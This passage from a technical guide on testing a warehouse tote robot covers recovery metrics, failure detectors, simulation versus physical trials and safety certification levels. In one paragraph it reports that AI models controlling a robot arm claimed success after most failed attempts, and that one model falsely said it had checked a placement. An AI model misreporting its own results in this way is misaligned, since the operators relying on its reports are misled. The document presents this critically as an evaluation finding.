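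Training for one fault can also help with another. Suh and colleagues retrained π0.5 with the scene camera blacked out in 20% of the training samples. Its success with a frozen scene camera rose from 2.7% to 53.0%, although it had never trained on frozen images. Jo and colleagues trained a correction program only on locked joints, and it raised average success under the highest friction from 55.1% to 59.2%. But retraining can also do harm. In a version of π0.5 that received no joint readings, training with a black wrist camera raised the rate of unwanted contact from 5.9% to 10.0% when that camera froze.

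The tote team should therefore add a fault to its list whenever an intervention, in the 320-hour run or at a customer's site, has a cause that isn't already listed. It should also keep a few faults hidden from the developers, as it does with totes and shelf layouts.

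## Measuring recovery

If an injected fault makes the tote robot drop a tote but the robot still delivers it in time, the trial counts as a success, just like a trial in which nothing went wrong. The success rate therefore does not show how much the robot relies on recovery, or at which step its recoveries tend to fail. To find out, the team has to score each step separately.

| Step | What the tote robot has to do | What to measure |
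|---|---|---|
| Notice the deviation | Detect that the tote has left the gripper | Share of deviations noticed; delay in seconds |
| Limit harm | Stop before it pushes or runs over the tote | Damage; contact force; distance to people |
| Choose a response | Decide whether to regrip the tote, leave it or call someone | Share of choices that could have worked |
| Restore the task | Get the tote upright and back in the gripper | Share restored; time taken |
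| Confirm success | Check that the tote is on the belt before reporting it | Share of false reports |

If the team scores each step only in cases that passed the earlier steps, the recovery rate is the product of the five success rates. A robot that succeeds at each step 97% of the time recovers from only 86% of its deviations (0.97⁵).

Some attempts should end in a safe stop or a request for help, for example when picking up the tote would mean reaching between a worker's feet. These outcomes are acceptable, but they don't count as recoveries.

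### How recovery affects the success rate

Let *d* be the deviation rate, the share of trials in which the robot goes off course, and *r* the recovery rate, the share of those trials that it still completes without help. Then

success = 1 − *d* + *d* × *r*

Suppose the tote robot goes off course with 8% of totes. If it recovers half the time, it succeeds with 96% of totes and fails with 12 per shift. If it recovers 90% of the time, it succeeds with 99.2% and fails with between two and three per shift, which meets the maker's claim.

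The failure rate is *d* × (1 − *r*), where *d* is the deviation rate and *r* is the recovery rate, so halving the deviations helps as much as halving the failed recoveries. But two robots with the same success rate can behave very differently. A robot that deviates with 2% of totes and recovers from half of those deviations succeeds 99% of the time, as does a robot that deviates with 20% and recovers from 95%. In a shift of 300 totes, the first goes off course six times and the second 60 times, and each deviation may delay or hit someone.

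The formula assumes that every failure starts as a deviation. If 0.5% of totes spill as soon as they fall, the team also has to subtract that 0.5%. The formula also treats all failed recoveries alike, although an undetected failure is worse than one the robot reports, because nobody will look for the missing tote.

A robot can also spoil a good trial by trying to recover from a problem that does not exist. If it raises a false alarm in a share *f* of normal trials and its response ruins a share *h* of those, then

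success = (1 − *d*) × (1 − *f* × *h*) + *d* × *r*

When false alarms occur in 7% of normal trials and a tenth of those trials end in failure, the 99.2% falls to 98.6% and the robot no longer meets the claim.

### Replaying the same deviation

A fair comparison of two policies has to start both from the same off-course state. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) provides 2,000 such states, half in the simulator RoboTwin and half in LIBERO. To recreate a state, the simulator resets the task and replays the recorded movements that led to the deviation. The policy under test then takes over with the original instruction and no record of what went wrong. Li and colleagues set aside 200 of the states in each simulator for testing.

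On LIBERO, a policy called UnifoLM succeeded in 98.83% of trials from normal starts but only 48.00% from the off-course states. The figures for π0.5 were 94.17% and 64.40%. A buyer who chose by ordinary benchmark scores would have picked the policy that recovered less often.

Neither recovery figure can serve as *r* in the formula, because of how Li and colleagues selected the scenarios. Four policies tried each candidate five times, and the researchers kept only those solved in 2 to 18 of the 20 tries. This removed the easiest and hardest deviations. They also left out deviations that the original policy repaired by itself, which would raise a real robot's recovery rate.

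Most of the LIBERO test scenarios did not arise from ordinary errors either. Random disturbances to the robot's movements produced 127 of the 200, and human operators created 31. On the 42 that did arise from ordinary errors, UnifoLM recovered 59.5% of the time and π0.5 58.1%, so π0.5's overall lead comes entirely from the artificial scenarios. These 42 put π0.5 at some disadvantage, since 12 came from its own failures and only five from UnifoLM's. They are also too few to establish which policy recovers better from ordinary errors.

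In RoboTwin, all the scenarios came from natural failures of four policies. Each of those policies recovered from only 15% to 20% of its own failures, while the best other policy recovered from 58% to 70% of them. The low rates are partly due to the selection, because each policy had already failed once from the same states. This selection also distorts the ranking. SmolVLA supplied 83 of the 200 test scenarios and came fifth of six, with a recovery rate of 33% overall but 44% on the scenarios that other policies supplied. The best performer, LingBot-VA, supplied none.

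The results are good evidence that success from normal starts does not predict recovery. They also suggest that many deviations are recoverable in principle, since at least one policy usually recovered from them. To estimate its own *r*, the tote team should use every deviation in its logs, including those the robot recovered from.

### Injected errors and real arms

Injecting the same error into every policy's trials avoids having to choose which policy's failures to use. FRBench, a benchmark from *RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), divides each trial into a normal phase, an error phase and a recovery phase. It scores recovery only after checking that the error has put the robot off course. Its simulated errors make the gripper close too early, let go during the lift, or reach to the wrong position or at the wrong angle.

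In the published simulation test, the gripper stayed open for about a second just as the robot began to grasp. The average success rate of π0.5 over ten tasks fell from 27.4% to 15.0%. On eight of those tasks, its average success rate fell from 20% to 3.5%. On the other two, pressing a stapler and opening a laptop, it did about as well as before or better, perhaps because neither task needs a firm grip.

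Liufu and colleagues also had people disturb real robot arms by moving an object, getting in the way or forcing a slip. On two tasks, pouring water and folding a towel, the ordinary π0.5 succeeded in 4 of 20 disturbed trials, while a version trained on recorded failures and recoveries succeeded in 15 of 20. The improvement is encouraging, but the training had covered similar disturbances, and Liufu and colleagues don't claim the robot could recover from kinds of failure that were not in its training.

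A third approach is to wait for the robot to make its own mistakes. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) ran 320 trials on a cheap real arm, testing four policies on four tasks with 20 trials of each combination. They define the recovery rate as successful recoveries divided by opportunities to recover.

| Policy | Successful trials, of 80 | Recoveries / opportunities | Recovery rate |
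|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 45 | 8 / 26 | 30.77% |
| Wall-X | 41 | 8 / 39 | 20.51% |
| ACT | 27 | 2 / 31 | 6.45% |
| SmolVLA | 26 | 1 / 31 | 3.23% |

Percentages with two decimal places make these results look more precise than they are. Eight recoveries in 26 are compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 52%, and the gap between π0.5 and Wall-X could easily be due to chance.

The formula also shows a problem with the counting. If π0.5 went off course in 26 of 80 trials and recovered in eight, it should have succeeded in 62, but it succeeded in only 45. The other 17 failures evidently were not counted as opportunities, although Yu and Qiu define opportunities as all failure events encountered. Including them lowers the recovery rate to 8 of 43, or 19%. Buyers can run the same check on any report that gives both rates.

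### Retrying after a reset

A developer can also make recovery look better by counting fresh attempts. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) presents 40 simulated tasks in which the obvious method fails. In one, a card lies too flat on a board for the gripper to pinch it, so the robot has to slide it to the edge first. General-purpose AI models controlled the arm by issuing commands, with up to three attempts at each task. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded 50.0% of the time on the first attempt and 86.7% within three attempts.

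On 34 of the 40 tasks, the simulator reset the scene to its starting state after each failed attempt. Those tasks account for 42 of the 44 extra successes. In a warehouse, a person would have to reset the scene, so each of those successes would include an intervention. Most of the rise in the success rate from 50.0% to 86.7% therefore came from retrying after a reset rather than from recovery.

Some of the improvement from retrying came from having more attempts. On the tasks with resets, success rose from 45% to 62% when a fresh copy of GPT-6 Astra, with no memory of the failure, made each retry, and to 86% when the model kept its memory. Learning from a failed attempt is valuable, but the tote robot cannot learn this way and still meet its claimed rate of one intervention per shift.

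The real recoveries occurred during the first attempts, in which GPT-6 Astra completed only 6.7% of the tasks without an error and repaired an error during another 43.3%. By the formula, it deviated on 93.3% of the tasks and recovered from 46% of those deviations. The deviation rate is high because the tasks contain traps, so it does not measure how often a robot would go wrong in a warehouse.

Xie and colleagues also isolated a single step by giving the robot the information that the step should have produced. When they told GPT-6 Astra the hidden cause of a failure, it succeeded on the next attempt 71% of the time, compared with 29% when the feedback did not name the cause. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 93% and 43%. Both models could usually carry out the repair, so their main weakness was working out what had gone wrong. A smaller model, Sonnet 5.5, succeeded only 61%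 of the time even when it knew the cause, which suggests it also had trouble with the movements.

The models were also poor at confirming success. On two tasks where the failure was hard to see, they claimed success after 85% of their failed attempts. In one trial, Opus 5.5 lowered a cube onto a transparent lid, mistook the lid for the floor of the box and reported that it had checked the placement. Instructing the model to check every goal raised its success rate from 0% to only 13%. The weighing belt and barcode reader would protect the tote team against such false reports, because they do not rely on the robot's own assessment.

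Repeating a failed action helps only if the scene has hardly changed. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 2,178 natural failures in simulation by the repair they needed. On one set of tasks, the policy OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 56.4% of the time when it only had to repeat the action and 41.9% when it had to adapt it. Success fell to 25.1% when it first had to correct an object's state, and to 7.9% when it had to clear something else out of the way. On the largest set of tasks, none of the six policies ever succeeded at the hardest level.

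*LIBERO-RECOVER* also reports that policies tended to repeat failed actions and often made the scene worse. The tote team should therefore report recovery by type of repair and limit retries, because a robot that has knocked a tote sideways twice may push it off the shelf on the third try.

### Failure detectors

Many developers add a separate detector that monitors the policy and raises an alarm when a trial seems to be going wrong. Agia scores these detectors on the share of failed trials that trigger an alarm, the share of successful trials that don't, and the time until the alarm.

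His own detector, Sentinel, has two parts. A policy typically plans several movements ahead and then plans again before it has finished them, so successive plans overlap. The first part measures how much the overlapping movements differ and adds up the differences over the trial. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit set from successful trials. The second part uses a vision-language model to assess from a video of the trial whether the robot is making progress. Erratic movement needs a quick alarm because the robot may hit something, but the alarm for a stalled robot can come later. Together the two parts detected over 97% of failures in simulated and real tests.

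Lowering the alarm limit catches more failures but interrupts more good trials. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the tote robot's deviations and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal totes. In a shift with 24 deviations and 276 normal totes, it would raise about 22 correct alarms and 14 false ones. If each false alarm called a worker, the robot would far exceed its limit of one intervention per shift. To stay within that limit, false alarms could call a worker for at most one of the 276 normal totes, even if the robot needed no other help.

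Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated when acting on an alarm is worthwhile. In simplified form, if a share *p* of trials would fail without the detector, the highest false-alarm rate that still pays is

*p* / (1 − *p*) × share of failures caught × saving per caught failure / cost per false alarm

Suppose 1% of totes fail and the detector catches 90% of those failures. If each catch saves one minute and each false alarm wastes two, the detector saves time overall only if it raises false alarms on fewer than about 0.45% of totes. This limit falls as the robot becomes more reliable, because there are fewer failures to catch.

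They applied the full version to simulated policies that stop and start again after each alarm, and assumed that a reset costs as much as ten typical successful trials. Even a detector that recognised every failure at once would be worth using only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of good trials. For a real detector, which reacted when the gripper stopped making progress, the limit with one policy was 1.0%, but it raised false alarms in 7.3% of good trials, so ignoring it would have cost less. That conclusion depends on the assumed costs, and every failure in the study was a harmless timeout. If a missed failure could seriously injure someone, far more false alarms should be acceptable.

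The value of an alarm also depends on what the robot does next. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored failed trials to many earlier moments and let the robot either carry on or run a fixed routine, in which it paused, put down anything it held and backed away. When it carried on, 14 of 66 failed trials contained a moment from which it had at least an even chance of success. The routine raised that number to 33. But the routine lowered the number from 51 to 41 of 87 for a version of the policy with random errors added to its movements. A recovery routine therefore needs testing with the policy that will use it.

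Published detector scores can mislead in several ways:

- In *RESCUE*, every failed trial ran to the time limit, so a "detector" that only counted elapsed steps separated failures from successes perfectly.
- *Progress Probes P²* (2026) averages detection time over the failures that the detector caught, a common definition under which a detector can look fast by missing the difficult ones.
- An alarm can be correct but late. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) measures the delay from the moment the failure began. One detector was late by an average of 27% of the trial's length on unfamiliar tasks.
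- Some failures look normal to the detector. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes real trials in which the robot's movements stayed consistent while it failed, so both of its detectors reacted late or not at all.

### Safe stops and requests for help

Testers have to score unnecessary safe stops as well as missed ones. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* describes the states to avoid as those in which continuing autonomously is unsafe or can no longer be justified. The tote team can stage some deviations that lead to these states, such as a tote lying against a dummy's leg, and others that the robot should correct without help. The team can then record how often the robot stops in each group and whether it stops before doing harm.

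Testers should measure the same two rates for requests for help, along with the delay before the request and whether the message to the worker identifies the problem. Help does not always work. A person took control from the off-course state in 50 of the *RoboRecover* scenarios and succeeded in 82% of them.

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets real robot arms ask for help. A vision-language model monitors the task and identifies a repair when something goes wrong, such as pushing down a stuck ring. If the robot has learned that repair, it tries it, and the model checks whether the task can continue. Otherwise, a person demonstrates the repair, and the demonstration becomes training data. On four tasks, the learned repairs raised average success from 77.5% to 87.5%. On one task, the rate of human help fell from 87.5% to zero over four rounds of training.

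A falling rate of help requests is a sign of improvement only if the success rate does not fall and false reports do not increase. A robot that stopped detecting its failures would also stop requesting help.

### Time to recover

The clock should start when the deviation begins, not when the robot detects it, because otherwise a slow detector would shorten the measured recovery time. Someone usually has to find that moment on video. The clock stops when the robot is back on its normal course, and the team records separately whether it went on to deliver the tote.

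Whether a trial counts as recoverable can depend on the time allowed. *RoboRecover* gives the policy a full new time allowance after the deviation, whereas *RESCUE* gives it only the time remaining from the original allowance. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tried a new allowance with one policy, 29 of 55 failed trials changed between recoverable and unrecoverable. The tote robot's three-minute limit includes any time spent recovering.

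Recoveries also reduce output. If 24 deviations per shift each add a minute, the robot loses 24 minutes, or about 15 totes at its average pace. The team should report the median recovery time and the slowest 5%. It should also count deviations that never ended in recovery, as it does with unfinished deliveries.

### A recovery test for the tote robot

At a deviation rate of 8%, the tote robot needs a recovery rate of at least 87.5% to succeed with 99% of totes. By the zero-failure rule, 23 recoveries in 23 independent trials would show that rate for one kind of deviation. The team can use its logs to choose which kinds to test, such as a tote wedged at an angle, a tote upright on the floor or a gripper that has closed on nothing.

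Staged trials show which step fails, but the overall recovery rate has to be measured on deviations that occur in normal running. About 80 would occur in 1,000 totes. If the robot recovered from 72 of them, the observed rate would be 90%, but the lower confidence bound would be about 83%, too low to support the 87.5% recovery rate that the 99% claim requires. The team therefore has to test the 99% claim directly on delivered totes. It should use the deviation and recovery rates to decide whether the engineers should work on preventing deviations or on recovering from them.

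## What simulation can add to physical trials

Collecting about 80 natural deviations takes 1,000 totes, and the team has to start again after every change to the policy. A simulator can supply extra trials with little extra work. It is a program that calculates how the robot and the objects move, draws the images the robot's cameras would record, and carries out the policy's commands in the simulated scene. A simulated trial directly measures only the simulated robot, so the team needs evidence that the real one behaves similarly. The kind of evidence depends on the job.

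| Job | Example for the tote robot | Evidence needed before the results count |
|---|---|---|
| Covering many conditions | Run all 4,096 combinations of six factors | The same conditions are hard for the real robot |
| Searching for failures | Find shelf layouts that make the robot drop totes | The real robot fails the same way when the team recreates the scene |
| Sharpening a real estimate | Add 2,000 simulated cases to 100 physical trials | The same cases tend to succeed or fail in both worlds |

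### Covering many conditions

A computer running 100 simulated robots at normal speed, with 96 seconds per tote, could try each of the 4,096 combinations ten times in about 11 hours. Trying each combination once with a physical robot would take 341 hours.

The resulting list of weak spots is useful only if the real robot shares them. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested this with five VLAs on nine tabletop tasks, in three simulators and on a real arm. For each policy, the change that did the least harm scored 0 and the one that did the most scored 1. The averages were:

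| | Appearance | Instruction | Layout | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.67 | not tested |

A team that relied on VLA-Arena would have worked on handling changes in layout, even though new objects were the bigger problem in the physical trials. The physical results are also rough, because each combination of policy, task and change had only five trials.

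A simulator can help identify which conditions are hard, even if it can't reliably predict individual trials. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) trained one policy on real demonstrations and another on simulated ones, then tested the first in the real world and the second in simulation. Across 15 combinations of task and object type, the two policies' success rates had a correlation of 0.86. But matched trials had the same outcome only 66% of the time, compared with about 49% expected if the outcomes were unrelated.

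RoboLab, the April 2026 benchmark on which π0.5 completed 28.0% of trials, is designed for broad coverage. Users can create a test in minutes by placing objects in a scene and writing an instruction, whereas reconstructing a real scene from images can take over an hour. The policies in the published test had been trained only on recordings of real robots, so they could not have learned the simulator's quirks.

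Yang and colleagues ran each of the 120 tasks ten times per policy. For claims about one task, or about differences of less than ten percentage points, they recommend at least 100 trials per task. Even that is a bare minimum, because if two policies each succeed about half the time, testers need nearly 400 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference.

However, more trials cannot correct a biased simulator. According to NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment*, an observed success rate of 90% after 1,030 trials is compatible with a true rate of 88.0% to 91.8%. If those trials were run in RoboLab, the range would describe only success in the simulator. If the simulator overstated real-world success by ten percentage points, the real robot would succeed about 80% of the time, well below that range.

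### Ranking policies is easier than predicting success rates

Suppose three releases of the tote robot's software succeed with 97%, 98% and 99% of real totes, and with 87%, 88% and 89% of simulated ones. The simulator ranks the releases in the right order, and the correlation between simulated and real rates is 1, but every simulated rate is ten percentage points too low. An engineer could safely use the simulated results to choose a release, but a buyer could not use them to check the 99% claim.

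Hickok's main experiment shows the same difference. Five policies, none trained on data from the real set-up, each attempted the same 45 layouts in simulation and on a cheap real arm.

| Policy | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, using Galaxea 0.5 to grasp | 38 of 45 (84%) | 29 of 45 (64%) | 20 points |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 of 45 (67%) | 24 of 45 (53%) | 13 points |
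| GR00T N1.7 | 25 of 45 (56%) | 11 of 45 (24%) | 31 points |
| π0.5 | 22 of 45 (49%) | 8 of 45 (18%) | 31 points |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 of 45 (24%) | 7 of 45 (16%) | 9 points |

The order is the same in both columns, but only one success in the real trials separates π0.5 from MolmoAct2, so the perfect match is partly luck. Subtracting the average difference of 21 points from the simulated rates would not correct them, since it would put MolmoAct2 at 3%. The rates differed partly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, and the arm kept moving it.

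Hickok's suggestion to treat simulated success as an upper limit on real success holds for this simulator but not in general. *DREAM* (2026) reconstructed two real tasks in simulation and also ranked three types of policy correctly, but nearly all the simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low. A team therefore has to measure whether its own simulator overestimates or underestimates real success.

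Simulators can even rank policies in the wrong order. In the comparison of three simulators, the average rank correlation with the real robot (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) was 0.70 for REALM, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER. VLA-Arena's ranking matched the real one perfectly when the instructions changed, but had no relation to it when the scene's appearance changed. A little extra training in REALM, to adapt the policies to the simulator, raised its average to 0.88. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compared SIMPLER's scores for another five policies with published results from real robots. The rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.60, which is equivalent to putting two of the ten possible pairs in the wrong order.

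RoboLab ranked four policies in the same order as RoboArena, which tests them on real robots. Chance alone would produce that match one time in 24. RoboArena reports ratings from head-to-head comparisons instead of success rates, so the match doesn't show whether RoboLab's success rates are accurate.

Agreement between simulated and real results also depends on the task and on what the testers measure. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation between simulated and real success across tasks was 0.96 for general handling but fell to 0.74 when three precision tasks were included. The policy placed a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real trials and never in simulation. *MANIGUARD* compared three policies in simulation and in reality and found a correlation of 0.91 for task success but only 0.09 for safety violations. One policy knocked over the same object before opening a drawer in both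 settings, so the simulator could reveal a kind of unsafe behaviour without showing how often it happens.

In most of these studies, the policies differed widely in performance. On the real arm, Hickok's best policy succeeded four times as often as the worst. Successive releases of the tote robot might differ by half a percentage point, and these studies give no evidence that a simulator could rank releases that close.

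### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

A team can use a biased simulator if it measures the bias. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present a method called SureSim. For the tote robot, it would work like this:

1. Draw a large set of cases at random from the operating conditions, each with its own tote, shelf position and lighting.
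2. Recreate every case in the simulator and run the policy on it.
3. Choose some of the cases at random and run them on the real robot as well.
4. For each of these pairs, subtract the simulated score from the real score. The average is the simulator's error.
5. Add that error to the average score of the whole simulated set.

As a formula:

estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs

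Suppose the team simulates 2,000 cases, of which 1,880 succeed (94%), and runs 100 of them on the real robot. The 100 pairs turn out as follows:

| | Succeeds in simulation | Fails in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in reality | 91 | 1 |
| Fails in reality | 5 | 3 |

In the 100 paired cases, the robot succeeded 92 times in reality and 96 times in simulation, so the simulator overestimated its success rate by 4 percentage points. Subtracting this error from the 94% simulated success rate for the full set gives a corrected estimate of 90%. This is lower than the 92% from the physical trials alone because the 100 cases happened to be slightly easier than the full set, with a simulated success rate of 96% rather than 94%.

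Adding the simulation results reduces the typical error of the estimate from 2.7 points to about 2.5, as if the team had run about 120 physical trials instead of 100. This modest gain comes from the three cases that failed both physically and in simulation. If the total number of failures in each had been the same but no case had failed in both, the physical and simulated results would have differed in 12 cases instead of six. The typical error would then have risen to about 3.4 points, and the team would have done better to ignore the simulator.

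### When pairing saves physical trials

In general, pairing physical trials with simulated ones helps only if the difference between the real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. Even a badly biased simulator can therefore help if its error is consistent.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim with a robot arm that picked up toy food and other objects. For one policy, the real and simulated scores had an average correlation of 0.72 over 60 pairs. Adding 700 simulated objects reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which saved over 25% of the physical trials. For π0, the correlation was 0.59 and SureSim saved just over 20% of the trials. When they left out one difficult starting position, π0's correlation fell to about −0.05 and SureSim no longer saved any physical trials.

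The correlation of 0.72 was calculated from averaged scores that gave partial credit. Each object had a real score averaged over five physical attempts and a simulated score averaged over 100 simulated ones. Badithela and colleagues warn that single real attempts are unlikely to correlate well with single simulated ones if the policy's movements are partly random.

Extra simulated cases eventually stop helping, because the simulator's error is known only from the pairs. The method also assumes that the paired cases and the extra simulated ones come from the same population. In this experiment, the extra objects came from an online library and were filtered to resemble the real ones, so the assumption held only approximately. If the tote team simulated mostly new grey totes while its customers used old clear ones, the correction could be wrong however many cases the team ran.

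*X4Val* (2026) can use simulated results that have no matching physical trial, which helps when the team cannot recreate a real scene. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulated data with bounds that stay valid no matter when the team stops testing, though its demonstrations are synthetic.

Pairing is unlikely to shorten the test of the tote robot's 99% claim. When only 1% of real totes fail, simulated and real results must differ in fewer than about 1% of cases for pairing to help at all. In Hickok's experiment they differed on 9% to 44% of layouts, depending on the policy, although those policies also failed far more often than 1% of the time. The tote team would do better to use pairing for quantities that vary more, such as the time per tote or the success rate with clear totes in dim light.

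### Searching for failures

Random simulated trials waste most of their time on cases the robot handles easily. Search software uses the results so far to choose the next case.

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for a likely sequence of events that leads to a failure. A learning program controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as scanner errors or changes in a pedestrian's speed. It receives a reward when the robot fails and a penalty for each improbable disturbance. In the tote robot's aisle, a collision in which somebody pauses and turns round would score higher than one in which somebody leaps sideways. The engineers supply the probabilities of these disturbances, and their figures can be wrong for real pedestrians.

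FATE-VLA searches over starting scenes. In the version that worked best on GR00T-N1.6, the software generates random scenes and sorts them by how much they differ from those it has already run. A second model, retrained on the results after each trial, predicts which scenes will make the policy fail, and the software runs the first predicted failure on the list. Kanwal and colleagues used 200 trials per search and repeated each search ten times. Choosing scenes only for their variety raised GR00T-N1.6's share of failures only slightly, from 35.6% to 36.5%, so nearly all of the rise to 65.3% in the full search came from the second model's predictions.

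The policy and the task were the same throughout, so the 65.3% depends on the search as well as the robot. Suppose the tote robot fails with 1% of totes, and all the failures occur in an unusual 2% of scenes, where it fails half the time. A random test of 200 scenes would find about two failures. A search that ran half of its 200 trials on the unusual scenes would find about 50, a failure share of 25%.

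Reweighting recovers the true rate if the team knows how likely the search was to choose each scene. Here each failure counts as 0.04 of a failure (2% / 50%), so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.04 / 200, which is again 1%. FATE-VLA picks the scene its model ranks highest instead of drawing scenes with known probabilities, so the team cannot reweight its results as simply. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove the robot is safe, because it may have missed the scenes where the robot fails.

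Testers can use red teaming with edited images to look for dangerous behaviour in scenes that would be risky to stage. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team used AI models to generate scenes with hazards and ambiguous instructions. A video model then predicted what the robot's cameras would show as the policy acted. In these predictions, the robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop with scissors on the keyboard when told to close it. The team then recreated these scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. The published examples show that the method can find real dangers, but they don't show what share of its warnings are false.

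The tote team should likewise recreate each simulated failure on the real robot, using dummies and soft totes, before spending weeks on a repair. If the real robot does not fail, the cause may be a fault in the simulator, which is also worth fixing.

### Video models as simulators

In a conventional simulator, engineers have to supply the shape, weight and friction of every object. A video model instead learns from recordings to predict the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's planned movements. The robot's control policy chooses movements based on the predicted images, the model predicts the images that follow, and the cycle repeats. A photograph of an aisle could be enough to start a trial.

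A Google DeepMind team adapted its Veo 2 video model to simulate a two-armed robot and checked the model's predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. Across 80 combinations of scene and instruction, the model ranked eight versions of a policy accurately but underestimated their success rates. It also correctly predicted that extra objects on the table would reduce one policy's performance the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar target object the most.

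However, each episode lasted eight seconds, and people scored the videos. The tote robot has three minutes per tote, more than 20 times as long, so errors have more time to build up. Contact was also a weakness, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

Later work has found the opposite bias. Many video models learn mostly from successful demonstrations, so they may show a successful grasp when the real gripper would have missed. According to *GroundedDream* (2026), two such models overestimated success most for the weakest policies, which made good and bad policies look more alike. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that extra training reduced these false successes and cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Both papers checked these results against a conventional simulator,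 so the error against a real robot could be larger.

*ProWorld* (2026) compared its predictions with results from real robots. Its model predicts both images and the robot's joint positions, and the success rates it predicted had a correlation of 0.95 with the real ones across three policies and four tasks. That is promising for ranking policies, but predicted success rates can be consistently much too high or too low even when the correlation is high.

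Realistic pictures are poor evidence that a video model is accurate. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied seven video models using 324,000 short generated segments, about 20 to 30 of which make up a full episode. Its scoring scale has a separate grade for videos that look stable and convincing but show the wrong outcome. The study found that following the robot's movements faithfully over a long episode mattered more than short-term realism. Even an average error of seven percentage points would be seven times the tote robot's permitted failure rate, so video models are more useful to the robot's maker for finding problems than for supporting its claim.

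### What has to stay physical

Contact is hard to simulate because, as Abuelsamen explains, the equations of motion change form whenever two surfaces touch or separate. For a rod sliding on rough ground, the standard equations sometimes have no consistent solution, or several. Simulators therefore use approximations, which may let objects overlap slightly. Whether a simulated tote jams against a shelf or slides past it could depend on a software setting. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that RoboLab has few tasks that need precise force control and none with soft objects such as cloth or cables. The tote team has to use the real machine to test jammed totes, slipping grips and the force of a blow to a hand.

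A simulation includes wear only if engineers add it. They can model a known effect, such as a motor heating up, but they need worn robots to learn how gripper pads, cables and gears fail. The same applies to sensor artefacts, such as a smear on a lens, dark bands from a flickering lamp or a false laser reading from a glossy label. Once engineers have recorded an artefact on the real sensors, they can add it to thousands of simulated trials.

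Simulated people follow a script or a learned model, so they cannot replace participants who might misread the robot. Many simulators also stop the clock while the policy computes, but people in a warehouse would keep walking during that time. Hickok stopped the clock in simulation and also held the real arm still during computation, without counting the wait towards the time limit. The median real trial lasted 197 seconds with GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with 38 seconds for Galaxea 0.5 alone.

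## What safety certification asks for and how test results count

A tote robot that had passed every physical and simulated trial so far would still have no safety certificate. A certificate is an assessor's statement that a named version of a named machine meets a named standard for a named use. Safety standards set requirements for protecting people, not for doing the job well, so a robot that left half its totes on the shelf could still be certified if it reliably stopped for people.

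A certificate may cover only the laser scanner or only the arm, so buyers should check what it names. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current standard for industrial arms, treats an arm as partly completed machinery because the hazards vary with the use. For example, an arm that is harmless with an empty gripper can injure someone when it holds a box cutter. The standard also avoids the term "collaborative robot", because only a whole application can be validated as collaborative.

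### From hazards to safety functions

ISO 13849-1 is the main standard for the parts of a machine's control system that protect people. IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains how designers use it. Designers first write down the machine's limits, including foreseeable misuse such as staff disabling a safeguard. They then list the hazards in every phase of the machine's life, including cleaning and repair, and estimate each risk as if the machine had no protection.

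Designers then reduce the risks in a fixed order. For the tote robot, they would first change the design, for example by lowering the top speed and rounding the edges. Next, they would add safeguards, such as a scanner that stops the wheels. Last, they would use warnings and training to address the risks that remain.

Each safety function needs a *performance level*, from a (lowest) to e (highest). The designer finds it by asking how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. "Often" means more than once every 15 minutes or for more than a twentieth of the operating time. If the injury could be permanent or fatal, the required levels are:

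| Exposure | Person can avoid the harm | Person can hardly avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Seldom or brief | c | d |
| Often or long | d | e |

People walk in the tote robot's aisles all day, and a collision could break somebody's hip. If they can usually step aside, the robot's stop function needs level d. But someone who walks out from behind a full shelf may have no time to react. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), either a hazard that arises too fast or a lack of space to escape is enough to justify a stricter level. A standard for a particular type of machine can also fix the level, as ISO 3691-4 does for driverless trucks by requiring level d for detecting people.

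A designer may lower the required level by one step if a dangerous event is unlikely, and trials of the policy could count as evidence of that. IFA names reliability data and the accident record of similar machines as possible grounds. The 2023 edition assumes that the event will happen unless the designer justifies a lower estimate in writing, and it no longer explains how to make that estimate. The tote robot's 300 hours without a dangerous approach would not be enough, because the true rate could still be one every twelve shifts.

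### What level d means

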